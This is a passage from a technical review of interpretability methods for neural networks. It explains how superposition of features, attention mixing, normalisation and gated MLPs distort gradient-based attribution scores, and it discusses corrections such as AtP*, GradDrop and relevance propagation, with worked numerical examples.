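| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
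| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | positive and negative | 3/8 |

Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Separate groups of features tended to occupy orthogonal subspaces, which limits how many features can interfere with any one feature.

The directions that features took depended on which ones occurred together. Features that always occurred together were at right angles when there was room. With less room they took adjacent directions, and with even less they merged into one. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten co-occurring features, the features within each set were almost orthogonal, so most of the overlap was between the sets.

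Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the main results. The Redwood group found that the boundaries between the regimes depend heavily on the activation function. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the regular shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model, but they expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes networks trained to compute the absolute values of overlapping features. Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), an exact computation needs two neurons per feature. With 100 features and only 40 neurons, each neuron served a single feature when the data was dense, but many when it was very sparse. In one network, a neuron shared by two features caused the first to raise the output for the second. Another neuron offset this by pushing that output below zero, and the final ReLU then set it to zero, the correct value.

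### Attributions between independent features

This kind of cancellation shows up in attribution scores. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, measured this in a version of the absolute-value network with six inputs and six outputs. Output j should equal the absolute value of input j and not depend on the other five inputs. They trained networks with 12 hidden neurons, which are enough for an exact solution, and with 10, 8 and 6, which force features to share neurons. Each input was zero 99% of the time in training. Because such sparse data make training unreliable, they trained each size from 1,000 random starting points and kept the best network.

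They then tested each network on 12 inputs in which a single feature was 1 or −1 and all others were 0. For every output, they computed gradient × activation at each hidden neuron and added up the positive and negative scores separately.

With 12 hidden neurons, an input produced only positive attribution to its own output and none to the others. In the smaller networks, each input also produced positive and negative attributions to outputs that should be independent of it, and these grew more prominent as the hidden layer narrowed. The network still gave the right answer because positive attribution exceeded negative attribution only for the correct output. The researchers present these results as colour maps scaled within each column of their figure, so the maps show where the attributions appear better than how large they are.

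The unwanted scores measure real interference that reaches the wrong output, where other contributions cancel it. Gradient × activation gives each neuron's contribution exactly, because each output is a linear function of the hidden neurons before its final ReLU. A researcher who looked only at the positive scores would conclude that the first input helps determine the fourth output.

Hamblin and colleagues also ran the networks on all 729 combinations of −1, 0 and 1. The network with 12 hidden neurons made no errors. In the smaller ones, the error rose with the number of active features, as the theory predicts. The unwanted attributions appeared even on the 12 test inputs, which were the easy cases, with one active feature each.

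Positive and negative attributions can also cancel because of the function a network computes. In a second experiment, the networks computed XOR ("one or the other, but not both") on six pairs of inputs. When both members of a pair are on, even a network with enough neurons shows positive attribution from a neuron that detects "either" and negative attribution from one that detects "both". Narrower networks also had attributions between unrelated pairs. One can tell these two cases apart in a toy model because its function is known, but in a real network the same pattern of scores could come from either the function or a shortage of neurons.

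The researchers looked for signs of the problem in the image classifier InceptionV1. For 20 random units per layer, they found the images with the largest total attribution to each unit. In deeper layers, the same images recurred across many units, even though the images that activated those units most strongly were nearly all different. Many of the recurring images showed one salient thing, such as a dog's face, so they probably didn't recur because they contained many separate objects. Superposition would explain the pattern, but this evidence is indirect.

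The main experiment used a tiny network with six features, no attention and no residual stream. It shows that superposition alone can cause attributions between independent features, but not how common these attributions are in a transformer.

### Evidence from real models

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. The idea arose because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this has other explanations. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the features remain orthogonal and don't interfere. Random starting weights can also lead neurons to serve several features, even in a network with more than enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Extracting interpretable features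 doesn't prove superposition either, because the extraction methods can find such features without it.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives a more quantitative argument that language models store far more features than they have dimensions. The squared overlap of random directions in n dimensions averages 1/n, so if interference between features caused most of a model's error, the error should fall roughly as 1/n. Shi and colleagues report an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open language models, close to the predicted 1. But the analysis treats each vocabulary item as one feature and examines only the output matrix, so it doesn't test the residual stream at intermediate layers.

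Superposition can also be tested with adversarial examples, which are small input changes that fool a classifier. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to them as superposition formed, because many small overlaps between features can add up at one output. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with a narrow layer and found that gradient-based attacks pointed in nearly the same direction as the best attack predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, the feature directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in image transformers, but they had inserted the bottleneck themselves in most of those experiments. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability, not that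 it is necessary.

Evidence that networks compute with superposed features is more disputed. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions, because its error was lower than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. A later analysis found that the training target accidentally included a linear mixture of the inputs, and without it, the advantage disappeared. But when other researchers removed the mixture and penalised large errors more heavily, the network did learn to represent features with shared neurons, using five to seven for each feature. Whether training produces superposition can therefore depend on how error is measured.

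There is strong evidence that output directions overlap in language models and that trained networks can use superposition. Nobody knows how many features share the middle of the residual stream, because there is no independent list of them.

### Features that are not single directions

The interference formula also assumes that every feature is one direction with one strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports counterexamples in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle. A circle requires two dimensions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles to calculate, for example, which day is a given number of days after another.

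Shi and colleagues also mention quantities that vary along curves. They distinguish a weak claim, that some concepts are linear, from a strong one, that all are. The counterexamples refute only the strong claim, and superposition requires only the weak one. Superposition can also include features with more than one dimension if each occupies a small subspace instead of a line, because subspaces can overlap as lines do. No one knows what share of a language model's features are circles, curves or other shapes.

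Overlap may also be useful. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which features that often occur together have positively overlapping directions, so each helps the network reconstruct the other. Some of these arrangements resemble the clusters and circles in language models. In such cases, part of what the formula counts as interference is information the model uses.

When a model represents the days of the week as a circle, the score for a single axis depends on where the researcher draws that axis. It therefore makes more sense to score the whole plane containing the circle, by taking the dot product of the gradient with the part of the vector that lies in the plane. This gradient × activation score is the same however the axes are drawn within the plane.

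## What a gradient at a mixed vector measures

### A position's score is a sum over its features

Gradient × activation gives each position a single number, g · x, where x is the position's residual vector and g is the gradient of the output M at that vector. To see what this number contains, replace x with the sum of its features, x = Σ a_i d_i + r:

g · x = Σ a_i (g · d_i) + g · r

Each term in the sum except the last is the score of one feature. It is the feature's strength a_i times g · d_i, the rate at which M changes as more of direction d_i enters the vector. The last term covers whatever the listed directions leave out. The equation is exact, even when directions overlap, because it relies only on the dot product distributing over a sum. A position's score is therefore a total over everything in its vector, and very different sets of features can produce the same total.

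Suppose two features have directions d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0, 1) and strengths 3 and 2, so x = (3, 2), and the gradient is g = (2, −3). Feature 1 contributes 3 × 2 = +6 and feature 2 contributes 2 × (−3) = −6, so the position scores 0.

If M is linear, this 0 correctly predicts the effect of deleting the whole vector. But deleting feature 1 alone would lower M by 6, and deleting feature 2 alone would raise it by 6, so both features matter even though their effects cancel. Because the two directions are at right angles, this kind of cancellation doesn't require superposition, only two active features with opposite effects.

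A contrasting prompt sometimes prevents the cancellation. Attribution patching multiplies g by the difference δ between two runs, so features with the same strength in both runs contribute nothing to the estimate. If the other prompt lowers feature 1 from 3 to 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged, then δ = (−2, 0) and the estimate is −4. If the other prompt removes both features, the estimate is 0 again.

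Trained networks show the same pattern. Hamblin and colleagues studied a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to curves, and looked for images that gave it both large positive and large negative attributions. In some of these images, the two came from different places, because one curve excited the unit and another inhibited it. In others, they came from different channels at the same place, where a single score would have hidden both. In several image classifiers, the summed scores of a layer correlated almost perfectly with the logit they were meant to explain, except at the pixels and in the earliest layers. The total can therefore match the output well even when many of the scores within it cancel.

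The residual vector is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so one can split g · x by source instead of by feature. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does this for transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLPs. If a component writes the vector y and a later feature reads direction f, the component's contribution to that feature is f · y. Repeating this step backwards through the network gives the same scores as gradient × input. The split by source is unique because the model explicitly computes each component's output, but not a list of features.

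### The gradient does not point along the feature

The gradient g need not point along the feature that matters, even in a linear model. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows this with data that contain a signal of strength y along (1, 0) and a distractor of strength ε along (1, 1). The model has to recover y. The weights that do this are (1, −1), since they give 1 for the signal direction and 0 for the distractor. These weights are also the gradient, and they point along neither direction.

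If the distractor were along (1, 2) instead, the weights would have to be (1, −0.5), even though the signal is the same. The gradient's direction therefore depends largely on what the model has to cancel. In a residual stream, the other features in the vector can act as the distractor.

With y = 1 and ε = 2, the data vector is again (3, 2). Multiplying each entry by its weight gives scores of 3 and −2, which add up to the correct output of 1. The signal alone would give scores of 1 and 0. The distractor adds 2 to the first score and −2 to the second, and these contributions cancel in the total but distort both scores. Scoring the two directions instead of the two entries correctly gives 1 for the signal and 0 for the distractor, but this requires knowing the directions, which the gradient doesn't provide.

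Kindermans and colleagues tested whether this matters in a deep network by comparing the weight vector of each neuron in VGG16, an image classifier, with a direction learned from the data. The learned direction captured more information about the neuron's output. They conclude that distractors largely determine the network's weights.

### Scores for absent features

When features overlap, an inactive feature can receive a nonzero score. If we add a third, inactive feature with direction d_3 = (0.6, 0.8) to the first example, x is still 3d_1 + 2d_2 = (3, 2). A researcher who doesn't know that feature 3 is inactive might estimate its strength with the dot product x · d_3 = 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4, all of which is interference from the two active features. Since g · d_3 = 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, the inactive feature receives a score of 3.4 × (−1.2) = −4.08.

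The three scores +6, −6 and −4.08 no longer add up to the position's score of 0. The decomposition is exact only when the strengths rebuild the vector, and dot products with overlapping directions don't rebuild it. Overlaps in a real model are usually much smaller than 0.6 and 0.8, which makes each false reading much smaller too, but a researcher who scores thousands of directions will get thousands of false readings.

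Interference also affects the rate g · d_3. Suppose M is 2 times the first entry of x minus 3 times the second, so that no part of the model detects feature 3. The rate along d_3 is still −1.2, because adding d_3 to the vector changes both entries. The rate correctly predicts the effect of adding d_3, but it isn't evidence that the model uses feature 3.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that a network computing with superposed features has to suppress interference, and must therefore respond differently to feature directions than to other directions. A gradient can't represent this difference because it is a linear function, so the responses along d_1 and d_2 determine the response along every other direction in the plane. The paper shows that even a quadratic function could not favour more directions than the vector has dimensions.

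### One vector, several splits

The vector (3, 2) isn't enough to determine which features produced it. It equals 3d_1 + 2d_2, 1.5d_1 + 2.5d_3, and infinitely many combinations of all three directions.

| Split of x = (3, 2) | Feature scores | Total score | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3d_1 + 2d_2 | +6, −6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.4d_1 + 1.2d_2 + 1d_3 | +4.8, −3.6, −1.2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 1.5d_1 + 2.5d_3 | +3, −3 | 0 | 4 |

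The feature scores depend on how x is divided, but their total is always g · x. Feature 2 accounts for −6 in the first row and does not appear in the last. Reporting positive and negative contributions separately doesn't solve this, because their sizes also change from row to row.

The simplest split isn't necessarily the right one. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, is often trained with a penalty on the sum of the strengths. If features 1 and 2 are the real ones, this penalty favours the last row, which is wrong but has the smallest possible sum of strengths for these three directions. Counting active features doesn't help either, because the first and last rows both use two.

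This ambiguity arises because three directions share two dimensions. With only d_1 and d_2, the split would be unique, but a method that learns its directions from data could still get it wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two orthonormal features and no superposition, where a hierarchy between the features and a sparsity penalty are enough to produce the wrong split. When two features are both active with strength 1, representing them separately gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using a single direction along the diagonal gives only √2, or about 1.41.

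The remainder adds further uncertainty. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* uses the same decomposition to divide an image patch's score among the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The latents' scores add up to g · x̂, where x̂ is the reconstructed vector. This sum differs from the full score by g · e, where e is the reconstruction error. Even a small error can matter when large scores cancel. If an autoencoder reconstructed (3, 2) as (3, 1.9), the error would be less than 3% of the vector's length, but the reconstructed score would be +0.3 instead of 0.

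More data of the same kind may not settle such questions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that functions that agree on every observation can still differ arbitrarily in the attribution they assign to an intervention that moves activations partly outside the subspace spanned by the observed ones. Access to the network removes this ambiguity, because one can compute the gradient directly, but it doesn't determine which features to divide the score among.

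### From positions back to tokens

Mixing across positions moves scores away from the tokens that caused them, as in the prompt about France. Suppose a single feature has strength 4 at position 1 and strength 1 at position 2. An attention head adds 0.75 times the vector at position 1 to the vector at position 2, raising the strength there to 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4. The output M equals this new strength at position 2 and does not depend directly on the vector at position 1.

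| Where one computes the scores | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, with the attention weight fixed | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 |
| After attention | 4 × 0 = 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 |

Both rows are correct. After attention, changing the vector at position 1 no longer affects the output, so its score is 0. But three of the four units at position 2 came from token 1. Someone who read a heatmap of the layer after attention as a map of the input would give token 2 all the credit.

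The two rows describe the same effect at different stages, so adding them would count it twice. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) states that such scores can be added only if they come from a "complete cut", a set of variables through which all the influence passes and in which no variable is downstream of another. The residual vectors at all positions of one layer form such a set, as do all their features together with the reconstruction errors. Scores from several layers can't be added together because later layers are downstream of earlier ones.

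In real text, the shift from one position to another can be systematic. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that when an entity's name spans several tokens, language models concentrate information about the entity at the last one. A middle-layer score may therefore fall on that token even if an earlier one identified the entity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scored the connections between components in five models, separately for each position. Between 64% and 74% of the total attribution fell on the position where the model makes its prediction, but the last word didn't necessarily contribute that much.

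The same caution applies to training data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) measures how much each position in a training document contributes to the document's attribution score. It notes that each position's contribution is a local gradient signal, not the exact effect of deleting the token, because the activations encode the preceding context.

Continuing the gradient back to the embeddings gives a score for each input token, because the chain rule traces every copy to its source. But the scores may no longer add up to the output, because real attention weights change with the vectors. If the weight in the example rose by 0.1 for each additional unit of strength at position 1, the full gradient there would be 0.75 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.15. Token 1 would then score 4.6, and the two scores would add up to 5.6 instead of 4.

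### The gradient is a mixture too

So far the mixing has been in x, but attention also mixes the gradients. In the forward pass, a position collects information from earlier positions. In the backward pass, it collects gradients from all the later positions that read it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives how the output of an attention layer at one position depends on its input at another. For a single head, without MLPs or normalisation, the chain rule then gives

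g_s^l = g_s^{l+1} + Σ_{t≥s} A_{t,s} Wᵀ g_t^{l+1} + (effects through the attention weights)

where g_s^l is the gradient at position s after layer l. The residual connection passes on the first term unchanged. The sum runs over position s itself and all later positions t, weighted by how much attention each pays to s, and the transposed matrix Wᵀ carries their gradients back through the copying step. The last term is there because a change at position s also changes where the head attends.

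The gradient (2, −3) from the first example could therefore be the sum of (2, 0) from one later position and (0, −3) from another. In that case, one position uses feature 1 to raise the output and the other uses feature 2 to lower it. But (2, −3) is also the sum of (5, −1) and (−3, −2), and the total doesn't show what each later position contributed.

Contributions from different later positions can also cancel within g. If one position contributes (2, −3) and another contributes (−2, 3), the gradient is zero and every feature scores 0, whichever feature directions are used. For a linear model this is the correct total effect, because the two influences offset each other. In a real network, each contribution is only an estimate, and a modest error in either can be larger than what remains after they cancel.

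The backward pass also begins with a mixture. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) describes gradient vectors as the hidden states of the backward pass. If M is the training loss for one target token, −log p, the gradient at the last position starts, ignoring normalisation, as a weighted sum of the output vectors of the whole vocabulary. The target has weight p − 1, and every other token is weighted by its own probability. Residual connections then carry this vector back to all earlier layers, and each layer adds its own terms. For a logit difference such as "Paris" minus "Rome", the starting vector is just the output vector for "Paris" minus the one for "Rome".

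A component can also affect the output in two ways from a single position, directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers that read it. The gradient adds the two effects, so they can cancel. Attribution patching sometimes gives a component with a real effect a score near zero, and Kramár and colleagues attribute some of these false negatives to this cancellation.

For this reason, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does not use the ordinary partial derivative to score how one part of a model affects another. Its method controls where gradients can flow in the backward pass to isolate the direct influence, then multiplies the resulting sensitivity by the strength of the source. In a residual network, a direct influence may skip many layers. These scores make the mechanism clearer, but they no longer predict the total effect of changing the source.

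### What gradient norms lose

Another way to avoid cancellation between features is to ignore x and use the length of the gradient, ‖g‖. In the first example this is √13, or about 3.6, so the position no longer looks irrelevant. But the norm measures the largest shift in the output that a small perturbation of fixed size could cause, as Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes*. In this example, that perturbation points along (2, −3), raising feature 1 while lowering feature 2, and there may be no change to the text that produces it.

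The norm has no sign and doesn't depend on whether a feature is present. If M is linear, the norm is 3.6 both for x = (3, 2) and for x = (0, 0), where there is nothing to attribute. The norm is zero when the contributions of later positions cancel inside g.

Despite these losses, norms can work well in practice. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up tokens into film reviews and online comments, and trained classifiers for which these tokens determined the label. They checked whether each method ranked the planted tokens highest. For BERT, the gradient norm found 87% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset and the type of shortcut, while gradient × input found only 29% to 59%. For an LSTM, an older recurrent network, gradient × input did better in seven of nine tests. The task suits an unsigned score because it only requires locating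 the decisive tokens. The results also come from a single training run per model.

The advantage disappears in more recent language models. Liu and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families on two datasets. They replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The norm of the target logit's gradient beat gradient × input in six of the twelve comparisons, including all those on Llama models and none on Qwen models. Norms that ignore the target token and measure the sensitivity of the whole prediction or its confidence did better than the established gradient methods in ten of the twelve. A method seems able to do well on this test just by finding the tokens to which the model is generally sensitive.

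Jin, Dong and Li (2026) ran a harder test in *RIFT*, replacing single tokens in synthetic retrieval tasks with random alternatives of the same kind and measuring how much the answer changed. Gradient × input had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 with these effects, while the effects of two different replacements for the same token agreed at 0.59 to 0.71. Part of the gap may arise because gradient × input predicts the effect of replacing an embedding with zeros, not with another token's embedding.

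Norms also depend on a token's position in the prompt. With attention weights held fixed, a token's influence is a sum over all its routes to the output, and early tokens have vastly more of them, as Jin and colleagues point out. The last token has few routes but benefits from the direct path along its own residual stream. Tokens in the middle have fewer routes than early tokens and benefit less from the direct path than the last token does.

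Chowdhury worked out the resulting curve for an untrained transformer, in which attention is spread evenly over all earlier positions. The curve is U-shaped, with large gradients at both ends of the prompt. In a version of Qwen2-0.5B with random weights and prompts of 2,048 tokens, the measured gradient norms had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted ones. An untrained model has learned nothing about which words matter, so this pattern can only reflect position.

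The valley was still there in the trained model's average over 200 documents. The largest norm was about 1,000 times the smallest, compared with about 100 times before training. Training also added sharp spikes, for example at document boundaries. Chowdhury concludes that the architecture sets a baseline that ordinary training doesn't overcome. The data fit that conclusion, but the similar shape doesn't prove the same cause, because a trained model attends very differently from an untrained one.

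*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also found broad, often U-shaped profiles. Its theory combines the effects of the causal mask, residual connections and positional encoding. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, attention rollout with adaptive residual weights reduced the mismatch with measured token influence by about 85%, compared with standard rollout and rollout without residual connections.

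By contrast, the replacement effects that Jin and colleagues measured barely correlated with position (−0.19 to 0.12). Their prompts were short (at most 307 tokens), and the relevant record could appear anywhere. The comparison across studies is indirect, but it suggests that a large norm at the start of a prompt may reflect the token's position more than its content.

### Failures that need no mixing

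If each vector held a single feature and attention copied nothing, features could not cancel each other, absent features would receive no false scores, and every position would represent its own token. Direct and indirect effects could still cancel, because that requires only two routes from one vector to the output. Gradients would still fail wherever the output levels off, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) does for x > 1.

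Integrated gradients gives the correct score for that function. However, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that integrated gradients can also fail if most of the path from the baseline runs through flat regions and misses the place where the output changes.

The choice of output to differentiate can create a flat region, where the gradient is close to zero. For the loss −log p, where p is the target token's probability, the derivative with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, and the derivative with respect to each other token's logit is that token's probability. These all approach zero as the model becomes certain of the target. At p = 0.99, the derivative for the target's logit is −0.01. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that the gradient can vanish in this way at the very token that states the fact one wants to trace. The gradient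 of the target's logit doesn't shrink for this reason.

Researchers can also introduce cancellation when they combine scores. To find a circuit, the part of a model responsible for a task, many methods give each connection between two components one score, summed over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the effect in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. They ranked the connections once by the sum of absolute scores and once after letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different samples of the data.

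Summing scores across positions also favours connections with small effects at many positions over those with a large effect at one. When Haklay and colleagues ranked connections by their largest score at any position instead of the sum of absolute scores, the top 1% changed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that only 7% to 13% of the total attribution cancels across positions in its five models. The two results are compatible, because a small overall loss can still change the ranking if it falls heavily on a few important connections. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date with a later year, keeping the positions separate produced circuits about as faithful as those found with summed scores, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

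## Errors from non-linear layers and corrections to the backward pass

A gradient can mispredict the effect of changing a feature, even when a researcher knows the features at a position and scores them one at a time. The gradient measures M's rate of change at a single point, but deleting or patching a feature moves the vector a finite distance, and in a non-linear network the rate can change along the way. Attention, normalisation, gated MLPs and redundancy between features all cause such errors. Most proposed corrections change the backward pass and leave the forward pass as it is.

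### How large the error is

If M is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives the error of a gradient estimate exactly. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* states it for masked tokens, but it holds for any change δ:

M(x + δ) − M(x) − g · δ = ½ δᵀ H δ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of M's second derivatives, at some point on the line between x and x + δ. It measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. Because δ appears twice, doubling δ quadruples the error if the curvature stays the same. This fits the expectation of Kramár and colleagues that attribution patching will work better for small components such as neurons and heads than for whole layers.

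The formula doesn't provide a correction because the theorem doesn't specify where on the line to compute H. The HETA paper also derives a minimum error for cases where no eigenvalue of H is close to zero, but this bound fails when H has both positive and negative eigenvalues. For example, if the curvature is 1 along one direction and −1 along another, a step that moves equally far along both has zero error.

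Curvature can explain why attribution patching often overstates effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* examined one connection whose estimated effect was far too large. As the connection's value moved gradually towards its value from the other run, the output followed a concave curve, so the slope at the start overstated the total change.

### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

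An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from every position it can attend to, then applying a softmax to the resulting scores. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is saturated, so a small change to the query or a key hardly affects the weights. A large change can still shift nearly all the weight to a different position.

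Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second. The first position's attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 0.9975. If a patch reverses the difference to −6, the weight falls to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. The slope of the weight with respect to the score difference is about 0.0025 at the starting point, so the gradient estimate of the change is −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03, about 3% of the actual change.

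Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among the queries and keys of the language model Pythia-12B, and many of these involved large changes in attention weights. Their corrected method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in the weights by the gradient of M with respect to those weights. In the example, it would use −0.995 instead of −0.03. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. AtP* still uses a linear estimate for the rest of the network.

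GradDrop, the second part of AtP*, deals with cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises M by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −5, the total estimate is 0. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's update. It then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1. In a model with 11 layers, one estimate would be 5 and the others 0, for a score of 5/10 = 0.5. This is only half the true effect, but because it isn't 0, the component no longer looks irrelevant.

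In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the three worst false negatives among the neurons. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation it corrects tends to depend on the particular prompt. They recommend the full AtP* for single pairs of prompts, but ordinary attribution patching for neurons over many prompts. Their tests counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects, so the results show how well each method ranks components, not how accurately it estimates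 their effects.

AtP* recomputes the softmax to correct for its non-linearity and uses GradDrop to separate some of the routes that the gradient adds together. Neither step separates the features within a vector.

### Normalisation ties features together

Normalisation rescales a position's vector to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so changing one feature rescales all the others, even those whose directions are at right angles to it.

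Suppose the vector (3, 4) has one feature along each axis, and M is the first entry after division by the vector's length, 3/5 = 0.6. Only feature 1 contributes directly to that entry, but strengthening feature 2 makes the vector longer, which reduces M. The gradient of M is therefore (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying each feature's value by its gradient gives scores of 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384.

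These scores add up to 0, as they would for any other vector. Scaling the whole vector doesn't change the normalised output, so the gradient along the vector is zero. Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) prove this for LayerNorm in *LibraGrad*, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the end of a language model, everything passes through a final normalisation, so gradient × activation for the last position's whole vector is almost exactly zero, even though the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

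The usual correction treats the divisor as a constant in the backward pass, which gives a gradient of (0.2, 0) in the example. This correction goes back to *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons gradient explanations are unreliable.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.384 | −0.384 |
| The same, with a constant divisor | 0.6 | 0 |
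| Actual fall in M after deleting the feature | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The correction makes the score of feature 1 exact but hides a real effect of feature 2. Deleting feature 2 raises M from 0.6 to 1, and the ordinary gradient predicts this increase quite well. Treating the divisor as constant ignores a dependence between features that is part of the model's computation.

The correction is easier to justify for patching. Kramár and colleagues cite Neel Nanda's argument that clean and patched vectors tend to have similar lengths even when they point in different directions. If a patch replaces (3, 4) with (5, 0), which also has length 5, M rises by 0.4. The corrected gradient predicts this rise exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts 0.64.

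### Gated MLPs count a product twice

Many recent language models use gated MLPs, which compute two sets of values from the same vector and multiply them entry by entry. If the two factors are 2 and 3, the output is 6. The derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so gradient × activation assigns 3 × 2 = 6 to the first and 2 × 3 = 6 to the second, for a total of 12, twice the output.

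Whether this is an error depends on whether one factor changes or both. Deleting either factor alone removes the whole output of 6, which matches its score. But a feature in the residual stream can contribute to both factors, and deleting both removes only 6, although their scores sum to 12.

The "half rule" halves the gradient through each factor, so each scores 3. This corrects the total but understates the effect of changing a single factor. The rule therefore works better for scoring the residual stream than for scoring the two factors.

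### Constants in the backward pass

Both corrections are part of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that starts with the output and divides it among the parts of each earlier layer in turn. The amount a part receives is its relevance, and the rules aim to keep the total relevance the same in every layer. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists rules for transformers that can be implemented as small changes to an ordinary backward pass.

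| Part of the model | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the divisor constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Smooth activation functions of the form x · Φ(x), such as GELU | Hold Φ(x) constant |
| Gated MLP | Halve the gradient through the product |

The first three rules have the same form, which Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, make explicit for vision transformers. They write each layer as F(X) = L(X) X + B, where B is a constant and L(X) is a linear map that depends on the input, for example through the attention weights. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

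derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L(X)) X

The first part is the map the layer applies to this input. The second part, which the method drops, describes how that map would change if the input changed. In the normalisation example, the gradient (0.128, −0.096) splits into (0.2, 0) for the first part and (−0.072, −0.096) for the second.

Jafari and colleagues propose relevance patching, which is attribution patching with such a corrected gradient and requires the same amount of computation. They tested it on 100 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and the second prompt swaps the two names. The table gives the correlation with measured patching effects, first for ordinary attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

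| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Because Jafari and colleagues did not hold the attention weights constant in these tests and GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, the gains for GPT-2 must come from the rules for normalisation and activation functions. The corrected estimates were least accurate for Qwen2 7B, the largest of the eight models tested. All these figures come from one task. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates have the right size.

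*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* holds the attention weights constant in its version of relevance patching. A serious drawback is that all queries and keys then score zero, because they affect the output only through those weights. In the prompt "The capital of France is", a feature at "is" that makes a head attend to country names would get no credit for doing so.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep this route open. Their method divides the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax:

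R_i = z_i (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j)

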